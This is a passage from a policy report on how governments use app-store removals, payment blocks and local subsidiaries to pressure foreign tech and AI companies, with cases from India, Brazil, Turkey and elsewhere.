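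In a separate direction, the government required Telegram to disable the editing of posted messages in India until 30 June. Telegram let users change the text and attachments of an old message while keeping its original timestamp. A fraudster could post something harmless before an examination, swap in the real questions afterwards, and present the timestamp as proof of a leak. Disabling editing prevents this for all users, including people who installed the app years ago. The government was still discussing the change with the company on the day of the delisting, according to sources in The New Indian Express' *Google removes messaging app Telegram from Play Store* (2026). The restriction on access was due to end eight days before the ban on editing, so for those eight days the ministry could only have threatened another block to enforce the ban.

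In October the ministry had Apple remove Bitchat, an app that passes messages between nearby phones over Bluetooth. It works without the internet, so network operators have no traffic to block. In July the home ministry's cybercrime center had already ordered GitHub, the code-sharing site, to take Bitchat down. Apple told the developer that the app included content illegal in India, which broke Apple's guideline that apps must follow the law wherever they are offered. The app stayed in other countries' storefronts, according to The New Indian Express' *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (2026).

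Neither app is an AI product, but some AI is moving toward a design like Bitchat's. Small models can already run entirely on a phone. If an app contained such a model, the app store would be one of the few places where a state could act, and the copies people had already installed would keep working without a connection.

### Apple's removal of Talkie

Apple went much further in November 2026, when it removed the app Talkie worldwide without an order from any government. Talkie is a companion app from MiniMax, a Shanghai AI company, in which users chat with invented characters, often romantically. It had about 11 million monthly users across its app and website and was especially popular in the United States, the Philippines and Mexico, according to ChinaTechNews' *Apple Removes AI Chatbot Talkie App Globally Over Alleged Inappropriate Messages* (2026). The stores rated it for adults, but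 users only had to state their age.

Australia's ABC and Britain's Bureau of Investigative Journalism collected accounts from parents who had found sexual and abusive conversations between their children and characters on MiniMax's app Talkie. When the reporters asked Apple for comment, Apple removed the app, citing sexual content. Between 17 and 18 November, Talkie disappeared from all 51 storefronts that carried it, according to tracking data in Faisal's *Apple Pulls MiniMax's Talkie From the App Store After Child-Safety Investigation* (2026).

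The reach differed from that in the Indian cases because Apple applied a different rule. Its guideline on local law depends on where an app is offered, so a government's order removes the app only from that country's storefront. Its rules on sexual content apply everywhere, so an app that breaks them can be removed from every storefront at once. A regulator with good evidence might achieve more by showing Apple that an app violates these rules than by ordering its removal, although Apple would be free to ignore the evidence.

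Even so, the worldwide removal had the usual gaps. Installed copies and the website kept working. Prokerala's *Apple removes AI chatbot Talkie from App Store over sexual content concerns* (2026) reports that Google still offered Talkie on 24 November, and that people had downloaded it more than 50 million times from the Play Store by then. Talkie then blocked its website for users in Australia and the United Kingdom, according to Cedar News' *AI companion app blocked in Australia after ABC investigation* (2026). The investigating organizations are based in those two countries, but the app was most popular elsewhere.

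### Relying on two American companies

Apple and Google usually obey local law because refusing would cost them far more than the app is worth to them. Apple sells phones in India and assembles a growing share of its iPhones there, and Google sells advertising almost everywhere. They lose very little by delisting another company's app, while the developer bears most of the loss, including new subscriptions sold through the store. This gives a state an unusually easy way to put pressure on an AI company that has no staff or assets in the country.

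The arrangement works less well when the app store's owner also makes the product. Google would have much more reason to contest an order to remove Gemini than one to remove DeepSeek. Apple and Google also answer to the US government, which could discourage them from enforcing foreign rules against American AI companies. And a state that leaves removal decisions to the companies has no say in them. The Philippines was one of Talkie's biggest markets, but Apple did not have to hear from its government before removing the app or let it block the app's return.

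States sometimes want app stores to reinforce a network block by removing VPN apps too. A Brazilian judge ordered this in 2024 but soon withdrew that part of the order. Removing VPN apps deprives people of tools they use for many lawful purposes, which is one reason civil-liberties groups distrust delisting even when the original target is unpopular.

### The case against secret orders

In India, the main objection is secrecy. The Supreme Court upheld Section 69A in *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), partly because the government must record its reasons in writing and the people affected can challenge them in court. Critics reply that people can't challenge reasons they have never seen. App stores make this worse by adding a company between the state and the developer. In its notice about Bitchat, Apple did not identify the illegal content and told the developer to ask the ministry.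 Android users who looked for Telegram saw only that the app was not available, so they couldn't tell whether the government, Google or Telegram was responsible. The Software Freedom Law Centre, an Indian digital-rights group, asked the Supreme Court in 2025 to strike down parts of the blocking rules.

Governments reply that publishing an order can draw attention to the material they want to suppress, or alert suspects to an investigation. They add that they must act on some threats before a hearing can be held, and that officials review the orders afterwards. Indian courts have been receptive to such arguments. In 2023 the Karnataka High Court dismissed Twitter's challenge to a series of blocking orders and ordered it to pay 5 million rupees in costs. In the Telegram case, the testing agency also defended the measure as a last resort, saying it had first tried removing individual channels,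 groups and bots.

That defence was possible because the agency had announced the restriction, its legal basis and its end date. The operators and stores still carried it out. The argument for secrecy is weak when an order concerns a consumer chatbot that mishandles data or sends sexual messages to children, though secrecy may be justified when it concerns a terrorist cell. Existing users keep the chatbot app after a delisting, and they need to know what is wrong with it. South Korea's commission could warn people to stop typing personal details into DeepSeek because it had made its concerns public.

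## Can a state cut an AI company off from local payments?

After a chatbot is delisted, existing subscribers can keep using it and paying for it. To stop these payments, a government has to act on the card networks, banks and instant-payment systems that carry them to the seller. States license many of these companies, and banks already check payments against lists of people and firms they are barred from paying.

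### How the monthly fee reaches the seller

Suppose a customer in Mumbai pays ₹399 a month for ChatGPT Go with a card on OpenAI's website. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani et al., 2012) lists five parties to such a payment: the cardholder, the bank that issued the card, the card network, the seller's bank and the seller. OpenAI sends the card number and the price to its bank, often through a payment processor, and its bank asks the customer's bank for approval over a card network such as Visa. The customer's bank can see who the seller's bank is, which country that bank operates in, the amount, and a code for the type of business, and it approves or declines the payment on that basis. The money follows, typically within about a day.

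The customer's bank is the easiest of these for a state to reach, since it needs a local license. India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), licenses banks and authorizes card networks. The seller's bank may be abroad, beyond the RBI's supervision, but since 2023 the RBI has also required non-bank firms that handle online payments to foreign sellers to get its authorization.

Instant-payment systems move money directly between bank accounts without a card. India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI) belongs to the National Payments Corporation of India, which operates under the authorization of the central bank, the Reserve Bank of India (RBI). A subscriber approves a standing instruction once in a payment app, and the fee then leaves the account every month. Brazil's central bank runs the country's system, Pix, itself, and the United States has made a trade complaint about this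 arrangement. Each central bank can give orders to every institution that takes part in its country's system.

App-store payments are harder to block. The customer pays Apple or Google, which keeps a commission, usually 15 to 30 percent, and passes the rest to the AI company. The customer's bank sees a payment to Apple or Google and normally can't tell whether it was for a chatbot or a game. To stop only the chatbot's subscriptions, a government would have to order the store to stop selling them.

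A central bank can also disrupt subscriptions without naming any company. From October 2021 the Reserve Bank of India made banks warn customers before each recurring card charge and get extra confirmation for larger ones. Many foreign companies' charges failed, and in 2022 Apple stopped accepting Indian cards in its App Store. Customers could still pay Apple through UPI or from a prepaid balance.

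### Spammers and their banks

The most detailed evidence that payments can be a chokepoint comes from research on spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced spam emails through to the sale. They collected nearly a billion web addresses advertised in spam over three months in 2010, identified the businesses behind them, and bought some of the goods. One order for pills involved a domain registered in Russia, a name server in China, a web server in Brazil, a payment page in Turkey, a bank in Azerbaijan and a supplier in Chennai.

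The researchers obtained bank records for 76 purchases and found only 13 banks on the sellers' side. Three banks handled the payments for more than 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study. Other parts of the business were also concentrated. For example, a single Russian registrar had registered almost 40 percent of the domains. But a spammer could buy a new domain for less than a dollar, and opening a new account for taking card payments required days or weeks of checks. The researchers placed more orders over the next four months and found only one new bank.

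Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse to settle card payments with the few banks that served spammers. They pointed out that American banks already refused some online gambling payments. Other countries could do the same, because only the customers' banks have to act, wherever the seller and its bank are.

McCoy and colleagues then studied what happened when sellers lost their accounts. Over two years they tried to place 676 orders with 25 networks of online pharmacies and 15 of counterfeit software shops. They completed 429, which went through 30 banks. During the study, owners of drug and software brands began complaining to the card networks about particular accounts. They would buy something from a shop and send the evidence to the card network, which identified the seller's bank. The network then warned the bank of possible fines, and the bank had to contest the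 complaint or prevent further sales (Krebs on Security, 2012).

All but a handful of the accounts disappeared within 30 days of the complaint. McCoy and colleagues examined the next purchases from the same seller, and compared 48 accounts that drew complaints with 185 that went out of use without one.

| After the account went out of use | Complaint (48 accounts) | No complaint (185 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
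| Seller used another account at the same bank | 11% | 36% |
| Seller moved to a different bank | 69% | 45% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 21% | 18% |

Complaints therefore forced sellers to change banks much more often than they ended sales. Pharmacy purchases failed slightly less often after a complaint than without one. Counterfeit software purchases failed after 6 of 16 complaints, compared with failures at 8 of 44 accounts that had drawn none. These numbers are small, but messages on Russian-language forums also described software sellers closing down. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference between the two markets to the persistence of one large software maker, which had pursued every seller and every new account. Changing banks was also expensive, because banks that accept risky sellers commonly hold back a tenth of a seller's revenue for three to six months, and a seller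 who lost an account could forfeit more than a million dollars.

The surviving sellers adapted. In 2010 about 90 percent of pharmacy payments carried the correct business code, but by the end of the study nearly 70 percent carried a false one, such as a grocery store's. Some software shops kept their accounts by dropping only the products of the company that had complained. Pharmacies began demanding identity documents to screen out investigators, and real customers cancelled their orders.

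A frontier lab could hardly copy these tricks, because it sells under one famous name, has auditors and large investors, and can't pass off chatbot subscriptions as another product. It would therefore find it harder than a spammer to protect its income from a payment block. But far more people would go on using its product. OpenAI gives most of its users a chatbot for free, whereas a pharmacy has no reason to send pills to someone who can't pay.

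The card networks' contracts may also give states some influence over the seller's bank. According to Krebs on Security, these contracts prohibit merchants from selling anything that is illegal in the customer's country. A government that had outlawed a service could report the sales to Visa or Mastercard, which could press the seller's bank, even on another continent, to stop them. The networks would presumably want a clear legal ruling first.

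### India's bans on card networks

The RBI has used its power over the card networks directly. In April 2018 it gave payment companies six months to store all data on Indian payments only in India and to submit a compliance audit. The rule was meant to give the regulator "unfettered supervisory access", according to The Business Standard's *India c.bank lifts curbs on AmEx after compliance on data rules* (2022). Finextra's *India lifts ban on Mastercard issuing new cards* reports that Visa, Mastercard, American Express, PayPal, Amazon and the US government lobbied over the rule.

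Three years later, some networks had still not complied. In April 2021 the RBI barred American Express and Diners Club from taking on new Indian customers from 1 May. In July the Reserve Bank of India (2021) did the same to Mastercard, from the 22nd. Existing customers could keep using their cards. The government told the upper house of parliament, the Rajya Sabha (2021), that the April bans would last until the companies complied fully and submitted a satisfactory audit.

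All three companies eventually satisfied the RBI. The Diners Club ban ended in November 2021, after about six months. The RBI lifted Mastercard's ban on 16 June 2022, after nearly eleven months (Reserve Bank of India, 2022), and American Express's on 24 August, after almost sixteen (Reserve Bank of India, 2022). The number of active American Express credit cards in India fell about 9 percent, from 1.5 million when the ban was announced to 1.36 million in June 2022, according to BQ Prime's *RBI Lifts Business Restrictions Placed On American Express*. The company said it had invested significantly in India before the ban ended.

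Indian banks bore part of the cost. BQ Prime's *RBI lifts restrictions on Mastercard in India* reports that RBL Bank, which issued most of its credit cards on Mastercard's network, was among the worst affected. But the RBI could keep the bans in place for months because cardholders lost nothing. Indonesia had to reopen PayPal within a day or so in 2022 because its block had trapped people's money. A government could copy the RBI's approach by ordering banks to refuse new subscriptions to an AI service while letting existing ones renew.

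The bans make it very likely that card networks would obey an Indian order to refuse payments to a named seller. They are much weaker evidence about whether the seller would then change its product, because Mastercard needs the RBI's authorization to operate in India, while OpenAI doesn't need it to offer a chatbot there.

### Gambling sites

Governments have often used payment blocks against online gambling. A 2006 US law barred gambling businesses from accepting payments for illegal online bets and led banks to refuse them. PartyGaming, a poker company listed in London, left the American market almost immediately, but PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed. In 2011 US prosecutors charged their founders and others with disguising players' payments as purchases of goods such as jewelry and golf balls. The law drove out a company with a stock-market listing to protect and left its customers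 to rivals willing to take legal risks. A frontier lab has much more in common with PartyGaming than with those rivals.

Several middle powers have adopted similar measures. Brazil's betting law of December 2023 forbids payment companies from serving unlicensed operators. Indonesia's financial regulator has banks block accounts linked to online gambling and publishes the number of these accounts. In August 2025, the Philippine central bank gave e-wallets, the phone apps in which many Filipinos keep money, 48 hours to remove their links to gambling sites.

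It is hard to tell how much betting such measures prevent. A count of blocked accounts leaves out the new ones that operators obtain, often by renting or buying them from ordinary people. Indonesia has also blocked gambling websites and arrested operators, so a fall in betting could have several causes.

### Civitai's card processor

Pressure from payment companies has already changed one AI business, though no state ordered it. Civitai is an American site where people share image-generating models and use them to make pictures, many of them pornographic. In April 2025 it tightened its content rules to satisfy payment companies, but its card processor still dropped it in May because the processor did not want to support a site with explicit AI-generated images. In late May Civitai also banned models and images depicting real people, citing both new laws and pressure from payment companies.

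Civitai kept operating and turned to other payment methods, including cryptocurrency. Its rule change applied to users everywhere, while none of the orders from Indonesia, Malaysia or the Philippines led to a worldwide change at Grok. A payment processor that threatens to leave puts a small company's whole income at risk, whereas a state can cut off only the income from its own residents.

Payment companies' power to drop clients worries people who want elected governments to set the rules. A payment company can drop a client over legal material, and in most cases neither the client nor its users can appeal to a court or regulator. The company also has little reason to examine each image when it can avoid the risk by dropping the site. It would be much slower to drop OpenAI or Google than Civitai, since it earns far more from them.

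### What a payment order would miss

No government appears to have ordered banks or card networks to stop payments to a frontier lab, though the order would be simple. A central bank could tell every local bank to decline charges from OpenAI's merchant accounts and tell the instant-payment system to cancel standing instructions to pay the company. A court can go further and freeze any money the company keeps in the country, as Brazil's Supreme Court did with Starlink's accounts in 2024, but OpenAI can serve Indonesians or Indians without keeping any money there.

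Free users would not notice a block on local payments. Paying users would usually keep their plan until the end of the month they had paid for, then drop to the free version. Those who subscribed through an app would be unaffected unless the government also gave orders to Apple and Google. People with foreign bank cards could keep paying, but they are a small minority in most countries.

Business customers can often pay from abroad. If a multinational company buys ChatGPT for all its staff, its head office in London or Singapore may settle the bill without involving an Indian bank. A purely Indian company has fewer options. India controls payments abroad through banks that the RBI authorizes to deal in foreign currency, so the RBI could tell them to refuse transfers to OpenAI. Even then, the company could buy access to a model through its cloud provider, and its bank would see only a payment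 to that provider.

A payment order works much better against a feature that only subscribers can use. Grok's image generation on X became subscriber-only in January 2026. Network operators could not block it separately from X, but an order to stop payments for X subscriptions would have reduced the number of people who could use it and left the rest of X running. The order would have taken weeks or months to affect existing subscribers, and it would not have affected images made with free access to Grok elsewhere.

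Labs also tend to reserve their most capable models and highest usage limits for paying customers. A payment order could therefore keep many individuals from using a chatbot's strongest version, while most people went on using a weaker one. That may suit a government worried about heavy use or advanced capabilities, but it does little for one worried about what a chatbot tells children, who mostly use it for free.

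### What OpenAI would lose in India

India is probably the best case for this kind of pressure because it has the most weekly ChatGPT users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). OpenAI counted more than 100 million there in February 2026. In November, the head of its Indian business said the number had doubled since January, but did not give a new total or say how many users pay.

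ChatGPT Go costs ₹399 a month, or less than $5, according to 杨's *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场* (2026). A subscriber therefore brings in at most $60 a year before taxes and commissions. OpenAI's worldwide annualised revenue is about $50 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue stalls at $50 billion despite GPT-6.2 launch* (2026).

If 5 percent of 100 million users pay for Go, those 5 million subscribers would bring in up to $300 million a year, or 0.6 percent of OpenAI's revenue. If the number of users is now 200 million and the same share pays, the figure rises to $600 million, or 1.2 percent. India would need about 83 million subscribers at the full price to supply a tenth of OpenAI's revenue. Some Indians pay for more expensive plans, which would raise these totals, but it would take many such subscribers to increase India's share substantially.

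App-store data show a similar pattern. India accounted for 16 percent of the world's generative AI app downloads in 2025 but less than 1 percent of in-app spending, according to Sensor Tower estimates in Rediff's *India Saw 16% Of Global GenAI App Downloads In 2025* (2026). These estimates probably understate what Indians pay, because Sensor Tower's *India mobile market Q1 2026* counts only purchases through Google Play and the App Store, not payments on company websites. Many Indians also had free subscriptions in 2025.

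Those subscriptions are now ending. OpenAI gave Indians who signed up from 4 November 2025 a free year of Go, and each subscription renews at ₹399 a month unless the user cancels (Business Today, *ChatGPT Go, Gemini Pro, Perplexity Pro*, 2026). Some users who try to cancel are offered three months at ₹99 each (Kanchwala, *ChatGPT Go India Users Get Three Months For Just ₹99*, 2026). OpenAI evidently wants to turn these users into paying customers, and it expects to announce new UPI features soon. An order that stopped new subscriptions or renewals now would hurt its plans for India more than its present income.

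Such an order would barely reduce use. In the example with 5 million subscribers, 95 million people would see no change, and the 5 million could move to the free version. OpenAI would also keep its advertising income. Prokerala's *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* reports that OpenAI announced in August that it would show ads in India to adults on the free plan and Go. A former Go subscriber would therefore still see them. The RBI could order Indian advertisers' banks to refuse those payments too, but a multinational advertiser could pay from abroad.

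A broader order would begin to hurt Indian institutions. OpenAI is providing more than 100,000 licenses for the education version of ChatGPT to Indian institutions, including business schools and the public hospital and medical college AIIMS New Delhi, according to *India is OpenAI's biggest student market globally* (Dhruvaraj, 2026). Exempting these institutions would leave OpenAI with more of its income. If the order covered them, students and doctors could lose a service over a dispute about a consumer chatbot, while people with free accounts would keep their access.

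## Does a local subsidiary give courts a hold on the foreign company?

A payment order can intercept a foreign company's money only as it leaves the country. When the company opens a local office, it keeps some money in the country and has employees there who must obey local courts. The office normally belongs to a local subsidiary, a company registered in the country and owned by the foreign parent.

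A judge who wants to put pressure on the parent can start with the subsidiary's bank accounts. Brazilian judges send freezing orders to banks through an electronic system, so a company can lose access to its money very quickly. Customers may also owe the subsidiary money, depending on who signed the contracts. Many technology companies sell from the United States, Ireland or Singapore and pay the local subsidiary only enough to cover its costs plus a small margin, which leaves it with little worth seizing. A court may be able to make a local customer pay its bill into court instead of to the foreign seller, but this doesn't require a subsidiary.

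A court can also summon the subsidiary's staff, fine them and, in some countries, have them arrested. But an AI company's local employees mostly sell, lobby and help customers, and they can't retrain a model. The subsidiary gives the court a local address for delivering legal papers to the foreign company. Without one, the court usually has to ask authorities in the company's home country to deliver them, which can take months. Some subsidiaries also hold licenses, as Starlink's does for satellite internet in Brazil. Most countries don't require a license for a chatbot, so AI companies seldom have one that could be revoked.

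### Making one company pay another's debts

Company law almost everywhere treats a parent and its subsidiary as separate legal persons. If a court fines OpenAI's parent company in San Francisco, OpenAI's Indian subsidiary does not owe the money. The court could try to seize the parent's shares in the subsidiary, but shares in a small sales office are worth little. Courts make exceptions when owners abuse the separation, for instance by moving money between companies to escape creditors. These exceptions usually make a parent pay its subsidiary's debts, whereas a state facing a foreign AI company generally needs the subsidiary to pay the parent's.

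Under Brazilian law, companies in the same economic group (those under common control) are liable for each other's debts to workers and breaches of competition law. The Marco Civil da Internet, Brazil's main internet law, applies to a foreign company if it serves Brazilians or if a member of its group has an establishment in Brazil. Article 12 makes the foreign company's local branch or office jointly liable for its fines, which can reach 10 percent of the group's revenue in Brazil.

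Under a 2019 amendment to Brazil's Civil Code, belonging to the same group is not enough to make one company pay another's debts. A creditor must also show abuse, such as mixing the companies' assets. Lawyers therefore disagree about how far group liability extends when no specific law creates it. The question is hardest for sister companies, such as X and Starlink in 2024, which have the same owner but do not own each other.

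### Brazil's dispute with X in 2024

Justice Alexandre de Moraes of Brazil's Supreme Court was leading inquiries into online attacks on the court and attempts to overthrow Brazilian democracy. On 7 August 2024 he ordered X to remove seven accounts used to intimidate a federal police officer, according to *X vs. Brazil* (Jost and Brito Cruz, 2024). Human Rights Watch reports that one account had reposted a picture of the officer under the word "Wanted".

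X refused, and its fines rose to about $26,000 a day. Moraes then threatened to arrest the company's legal representative in Brazil. X responded by closing its Brazilian office "effective immediately", which left the court without the people and address through which it had been dealing with the company. Brazilians could still use the service.

On 28 August, Moraes gave X 24 hours to name a new representative or face suspension, an order the court delivered by replying to a post on X. Elon Musk responded with mocking AI-generated pictures, and the deadline passed.

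Moraes ordered the suspension on 30 August. Rosati and Carvalho (2024), in *Brazil judge bans Elon Musk’s X*, report that he gave Anatel, the telecom regulator, 24 hours to put the ban into effect. Internet providers had five days to block X, and Apple and Google had five days to remove its app from their stores. Anyone who reached X through a VPN risked a fine of 50,000 reais (about $8,900) a day. The order also covered VPN apps, but Moraes soon withdrew that part and kept the fine. A chamber of the court upheld the suspension on 2 September.

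The ban cut X off from about 20 million active users, but it did not get the fines paid. The court had already tried to seize X's assets in Brazil. At the end of August it froze the assets of Starlink, which belongs to Musk's rocket company SpaceX, because it considered Starlink and X part of the same "de facto" economic group. According to *Elon Musk backs down in fight with Brazil* (Carvalho, 2024), the freeze covered two Starlink companies' bank accounts, real estate, cars, boats and aircraft. Moraes also told the central bank to stop Starlink from sending money abroad or receiving it.

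Starlink had about 225,000 broadband contracts in Brazil, or 0.5 percent of the market. It informally told Anatel that it would not block X, then reversed its position within days. It called the freeze illegal but said it was complying with the blocking order.

In mid-September the court took about 18 million reais from the two companies' bank accounts, mostly Starlink's, to cover X's fines, and lifted the freeze. A few days later many Brazilians could reach X again because it had moved its traffic to Cloudflare's network. The court set a new fine of 5 million reais a day for evading the ban and made Starlink jointly liable. On 20 September the Brazilian press reported that X had appointed a representative again. X removed the user accounts at issue and paid 28.6 million reais in total (about $5.2 million), and Moraes lifted the suspension on 8 October.

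### Which measure moved the company

The fines alone probably did not make X comply. Musk could easily afford $5.2 million, and X let its debt grow for weeks before paying. The suspension did not produce a quick result either. In its first days, Carvalho said Musk seemed willing to accept it because it raised his profile as a defender of free speech.

Both the suspension of X and the threat to Starlink were in force when X gave in, and the public record doesn't separate their effects. Brazilian media reported that Musk gave in because of the damage to Starlink, according to Human Rights Watch, but the timing only partly supports this. Starlink agreed to block X while its accounts were frozen, so the freeze is a good explanation for Starlink's own reversal. X held out throughout the freeze and began to comply about a week after it ended. By then, however, the court had taken Starlink's money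 for X's debts and could do so again under the new daily fine. X had also been offline for three weeks, with local elections approaching, and many of its Brazilian users had joined rivals such as Bluesky.

X's subsidiary gave Brazil's courts little leverage because X could close the office as soon as a judge put pressure on it. Its sister company Starlink was harder to withdraw because it had a license, equipment and paying customers in Brazil. Few AI companies have a sister company with similar local assets and customers.

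The court's demands were also modest by the standards of AI regulation. It ordered X to suspend named accounts, appoint a representative and pay fines. X could comply without changing how its service worked, and the court could easily check each item.

### Was the process fair?

Critics object first that Moraes issued many of his orders under seal. The public learned about some of them only because a US congressional committee subpoenaed X and published them. They showed he had ordered X to suspend about 150 profiles in recent years. Human Rights Watch objects that he suspended whole accounts indefinitely instead of removing particular posts, and did not tell the owners how to regain access. It also found no discussion of users' rights in the leaked decisions, and considers the VPN fine disproportionate because it punished people for reading and posting.

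Jost and Brito Cruz criticize the court for ruling that X could not appeal on behalf of its users. Many users can't defend themselves in court, so this ruling may leave nobody able to contest an order against them.

The court answered that X had disobeyed repeatedly and deliberately, and that a company can't choose which rulings to follow. On the appeal, it held that X had no standing to defend other people's rights. Jost and Brito Cruz accept much of the first argument. They think no other measure was available to enforce the court's orders, though they add that the case can't be fully assessed because it is sealed.

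The Starlink freeze is harder to defend than the suspension. X had ignored orders, but Starlink had not disobeyed any when the court froze its accounts. Jost and Brito Cruz say that Starlink's later refusal to block X strengthened the argument that the two companies acted as one. But that refusal came after the freeze, so it could not have justified the freeze at the time. A state that collects one company's debts from another may also discourage foreign companies from investing there.

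The legal question is simpler for Grok because Starlink, X and Grok now belong to one corporate group. xAI bought X in 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX in November over Grok's sexualized images (C-Level Folha, *Oregon e Virgínia processam SpaceX por imagens sexualizadas geradas por IA*, 2026). A Brazilian court that wanted to collect a fine over Grok from Starlink would no longer have to rely on Musk's ownership of separate companies, but it would still need a legal basis for making one member of the group pay for another.

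### Brazil's case against Grok

Brazil had dealt with Grok before the January 2026 scandal. In December 2024 it ordered X to stop using children's data to train AI and gave the company five business days to comply, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). In a related proceeding, X told Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, that it considered the safety risks of Grok's data processing minimal. In January 2026, ANPD (2026) contrasted this assessment with the large number of sexualized images Grok had since produced, and noted that app stores rated Grok as suitable for 12-year-olds.

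Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok in January, but Brazil made demands of X's local subsidiary, X Brasil. On 20 January, the federal prosecutors (MPF), the national consumer secretariat (Senacon) and the data protection authority (ANPD) issued a joint recommendation to X Brasil as "controller" of the platform. They relied on a rule in the Marco Civil, Brazil's internet law, that Brazilian law binds a foreign company if it serves Brazilians or has a member of its corporate group in the country.

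The authorities asked X Brasil to immediately stop Grok from generating sexualized images of children, or of identifiable adults without their consent. They asked X to set up procedures within 30 days for finding and deleting the existing images. They also wanted monthly reports on suspended accounts, a way for victims to complain, and a formal assessment of the risks to personal data. X had until 27 January to confirm that it had taken the first step and to give a timetable for the rest.

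Idec, a Brazilian consumer group, wanted a suspension and compared the recommendation to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire" (Dias, 2026, *X Tried to Sidestep Brazil's Inquiry on AI Deepfakes*).

In its reply of 27 January, X Brasil argued that it was legally separate from X Corp., which runs the platform, and xAI, which runs Grok. It said it "does not possess technical or legal means to intervene" in how the platform works. That may well be true of the employees in São Paulo, but the same letter described safeguards that had supposedly blocked such images worldwide since 20 January. The company also claimed to have removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts. X Brasil could evidently get information from the people who controlled Grok, and could presumably pass demands to them too. In August it filed a plan with Brazil's electoral court that covered both X and Grok (X Brasil, 2026).

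Mariana Valente, a law professor whom Dias interviewed, says Brazilian courts have long rejected the argument that the companies are separate. Meta had tried it in a 2024 antitrust case. The authorities did not accept it either, and on 11 February the ANPD and Senacon ordered X to stop every version of Grok from generating the images and to submit proof within five business days. The prosecutors required monthly figures on removed posts and suspended accounts. Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026) lists fines, sanctions proceedings and court action among the possible consequences of not complying.

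Between 9 and 16 January, ANPD staff tested the free versions of Grok on pictures of a colleague and found X's safeguards insufficient. When the authorities issued the February order, they said preliminary tests still showed failures. Unlike Reuters' reporters, the Brazilian officials presumably ran their tests from inside the country making the demands, so their results suggest X had not fixed the problem even there.

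The ANPD's case then slowed down. In April, a preliminary decision on X was due by the end of June, and the evidence X had submitted was "largely self-declaratory", according to *Brazil's probe into Grok AI deepfakes to reach preliminary decision by June* (Figueiredo, 2026). The authority does not appear to have announced that decision by early December. It was still working on the wider problem on 27 November, when it, the justice ministry and the federal police were checking AI platforms' safeguards against sexual images of children, according to *Brasil cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (Jornal de Brasília, 2026).

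Indonesia got a written commitment from X after 22 days. Brazil's demands were more detailed, and its officials tested the result instead of relying on the company's letter. But X kept serving Brazilians throughout, so it had less reason to hurry.

### Fines and damages

In August 2026 the ANPD reached a decision against another foreign company, fining TikTok 153.7 million reais (roughly $29 million) for failing to protect the data of children and adolescents. Its announcement reports that ByteDance, TikTok's owner, also committed to a plan to correct the violations (ANPD, 2026). ANPD's *Despacho Decisório 27* (2026), a sanctions decision signed the day before that announcement, explains how the authority collects an unpaid fine. Government lawyers can enforce the fine in court, and the company can be listed on the federal registers of debtors. A listing can stop the company from getting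 public credit or contracts, but this matters only if it does business in Brazil.

Brazil's data protection law caps fines at 2 percent of the group's revenue in Brazil, up to 50 million reais per violation. An AI company that earned 500 million reais a year there would risk at most 10 million reais per violation under that law, or 50 million under the Marco Civil's 10 percent limit. Both limits depend on Brazilian revenue, so a lab that earns little in Brazil would face only small fines.

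The ANPD can also restrict a service's features. It suspended livestreams on the chat platform Discord before turning its attention to other services, including ChatGPT, according to *Novo ‘xerife’ das redes no Brasil, agência mira WhatsApp, Instagram, ChatGPT* (Panho, 2026). A similar order against Grok's image editing would target the harm more precisely than a network block, but only X or xAI could carry it out.

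Victims can sue as well. A São Paulo appeals court ordered X to pay 30,000 reais (about $5,700) to a woman after someone used Grok to make sexualized images of her. The Brazilian Report says the court held X responsible because it profits from the technology and had failed to prevent the misuse. But the judges reduced the award from almost 57,000 reais. X would have to pay more than 950 such awards to match what it paid in 2024, so individual lawsuits will put real pressure on it only if thousands of victims sue or courts award much more.

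### Laws that require a local representative

X's closed office shows why governments increasingly require foreign companies to keep a representative in the country, though the representative's duties vary from law to law. European data protection law requires many companies outside the EU to name an agent there, which they can hire from a specialist firm. The agent can receive letters and answer questions but holds none of the client's money. DeepSeek appointed a Korean law firm in 2025, which gave South Korea's regulator a similar contact.

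South Korea has since extended the requirement to AI in general. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires large foreign AI companies to appoint a domestic representative. A company counts as large if, for example, it has a million daily users in the country. The maximum fine for failing to appoint one is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A frontier lab would comply mainly to stay on good terms with the government.

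Turkey made it much more expensive to refuse to appoint a representative. Under a 2020 law, it can fine a large social network that has none, then ban Turkish companies from advertising on it, and finally slow its traffic by up to 90 percent. Twitter agreed to appoint a representative in March 2021, after the fines and the advertising ban but before the slowdown began. Because Turkey could increase the pressure gradually, it never had to block the service completely.

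India's 2021 rules put more responsibility on individuals. A social media company with more than 5 million Indian users must have a compliance officer who lives in India and can be prosecuted if the company breaks the rules. This requirement doesn't cover most chatbots, because they aren't social media, but it does cover X, where Grok operates.

Opponents call such rules hostage-taking laws. In 2016 Brazilian police arrested Facebook's vice president for Latin America because WhatsApp, which Facebook owned, had not handed over messages in a drug case. He did not work for WhatsApp, and WhatsApp said it did not have the messages. A higher court freed him the next day. In Russia, Apple and Google removed an opposition voting app during the 2021 election, within hours of the authorities threatening to prosecute their local staff. This shows how useful the same power is to a government trying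 to suppress its critics.

Governments reply that they need someone to notify, and that a company without a representative may learn of an order only when its service is blocked. They can also protect individuals by requiring the representative to be a company. Brazil's Supreme Court did this in June 2025, when it ruled that internet companies operating in Brazil must be represented there by a legal entity with power to carry out court orders and pay fines. This reduces the incentive to threaten employees, though a judge could still threaten whoever manages that entity.

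Seizing a subsidiary's money can also end the state's hold on the company. Russian bailiffs seized the bank account of Google's Russian subsidiary in 2022, and the subsidiary filed for bankruptcy. Google closed most of its commercial business in Russia but kept free services such as Search and YouTube available. After that, Russia's remaining ways to pressure Google were mostly technical, such as slowing its traffic.

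### Companies with no local presence

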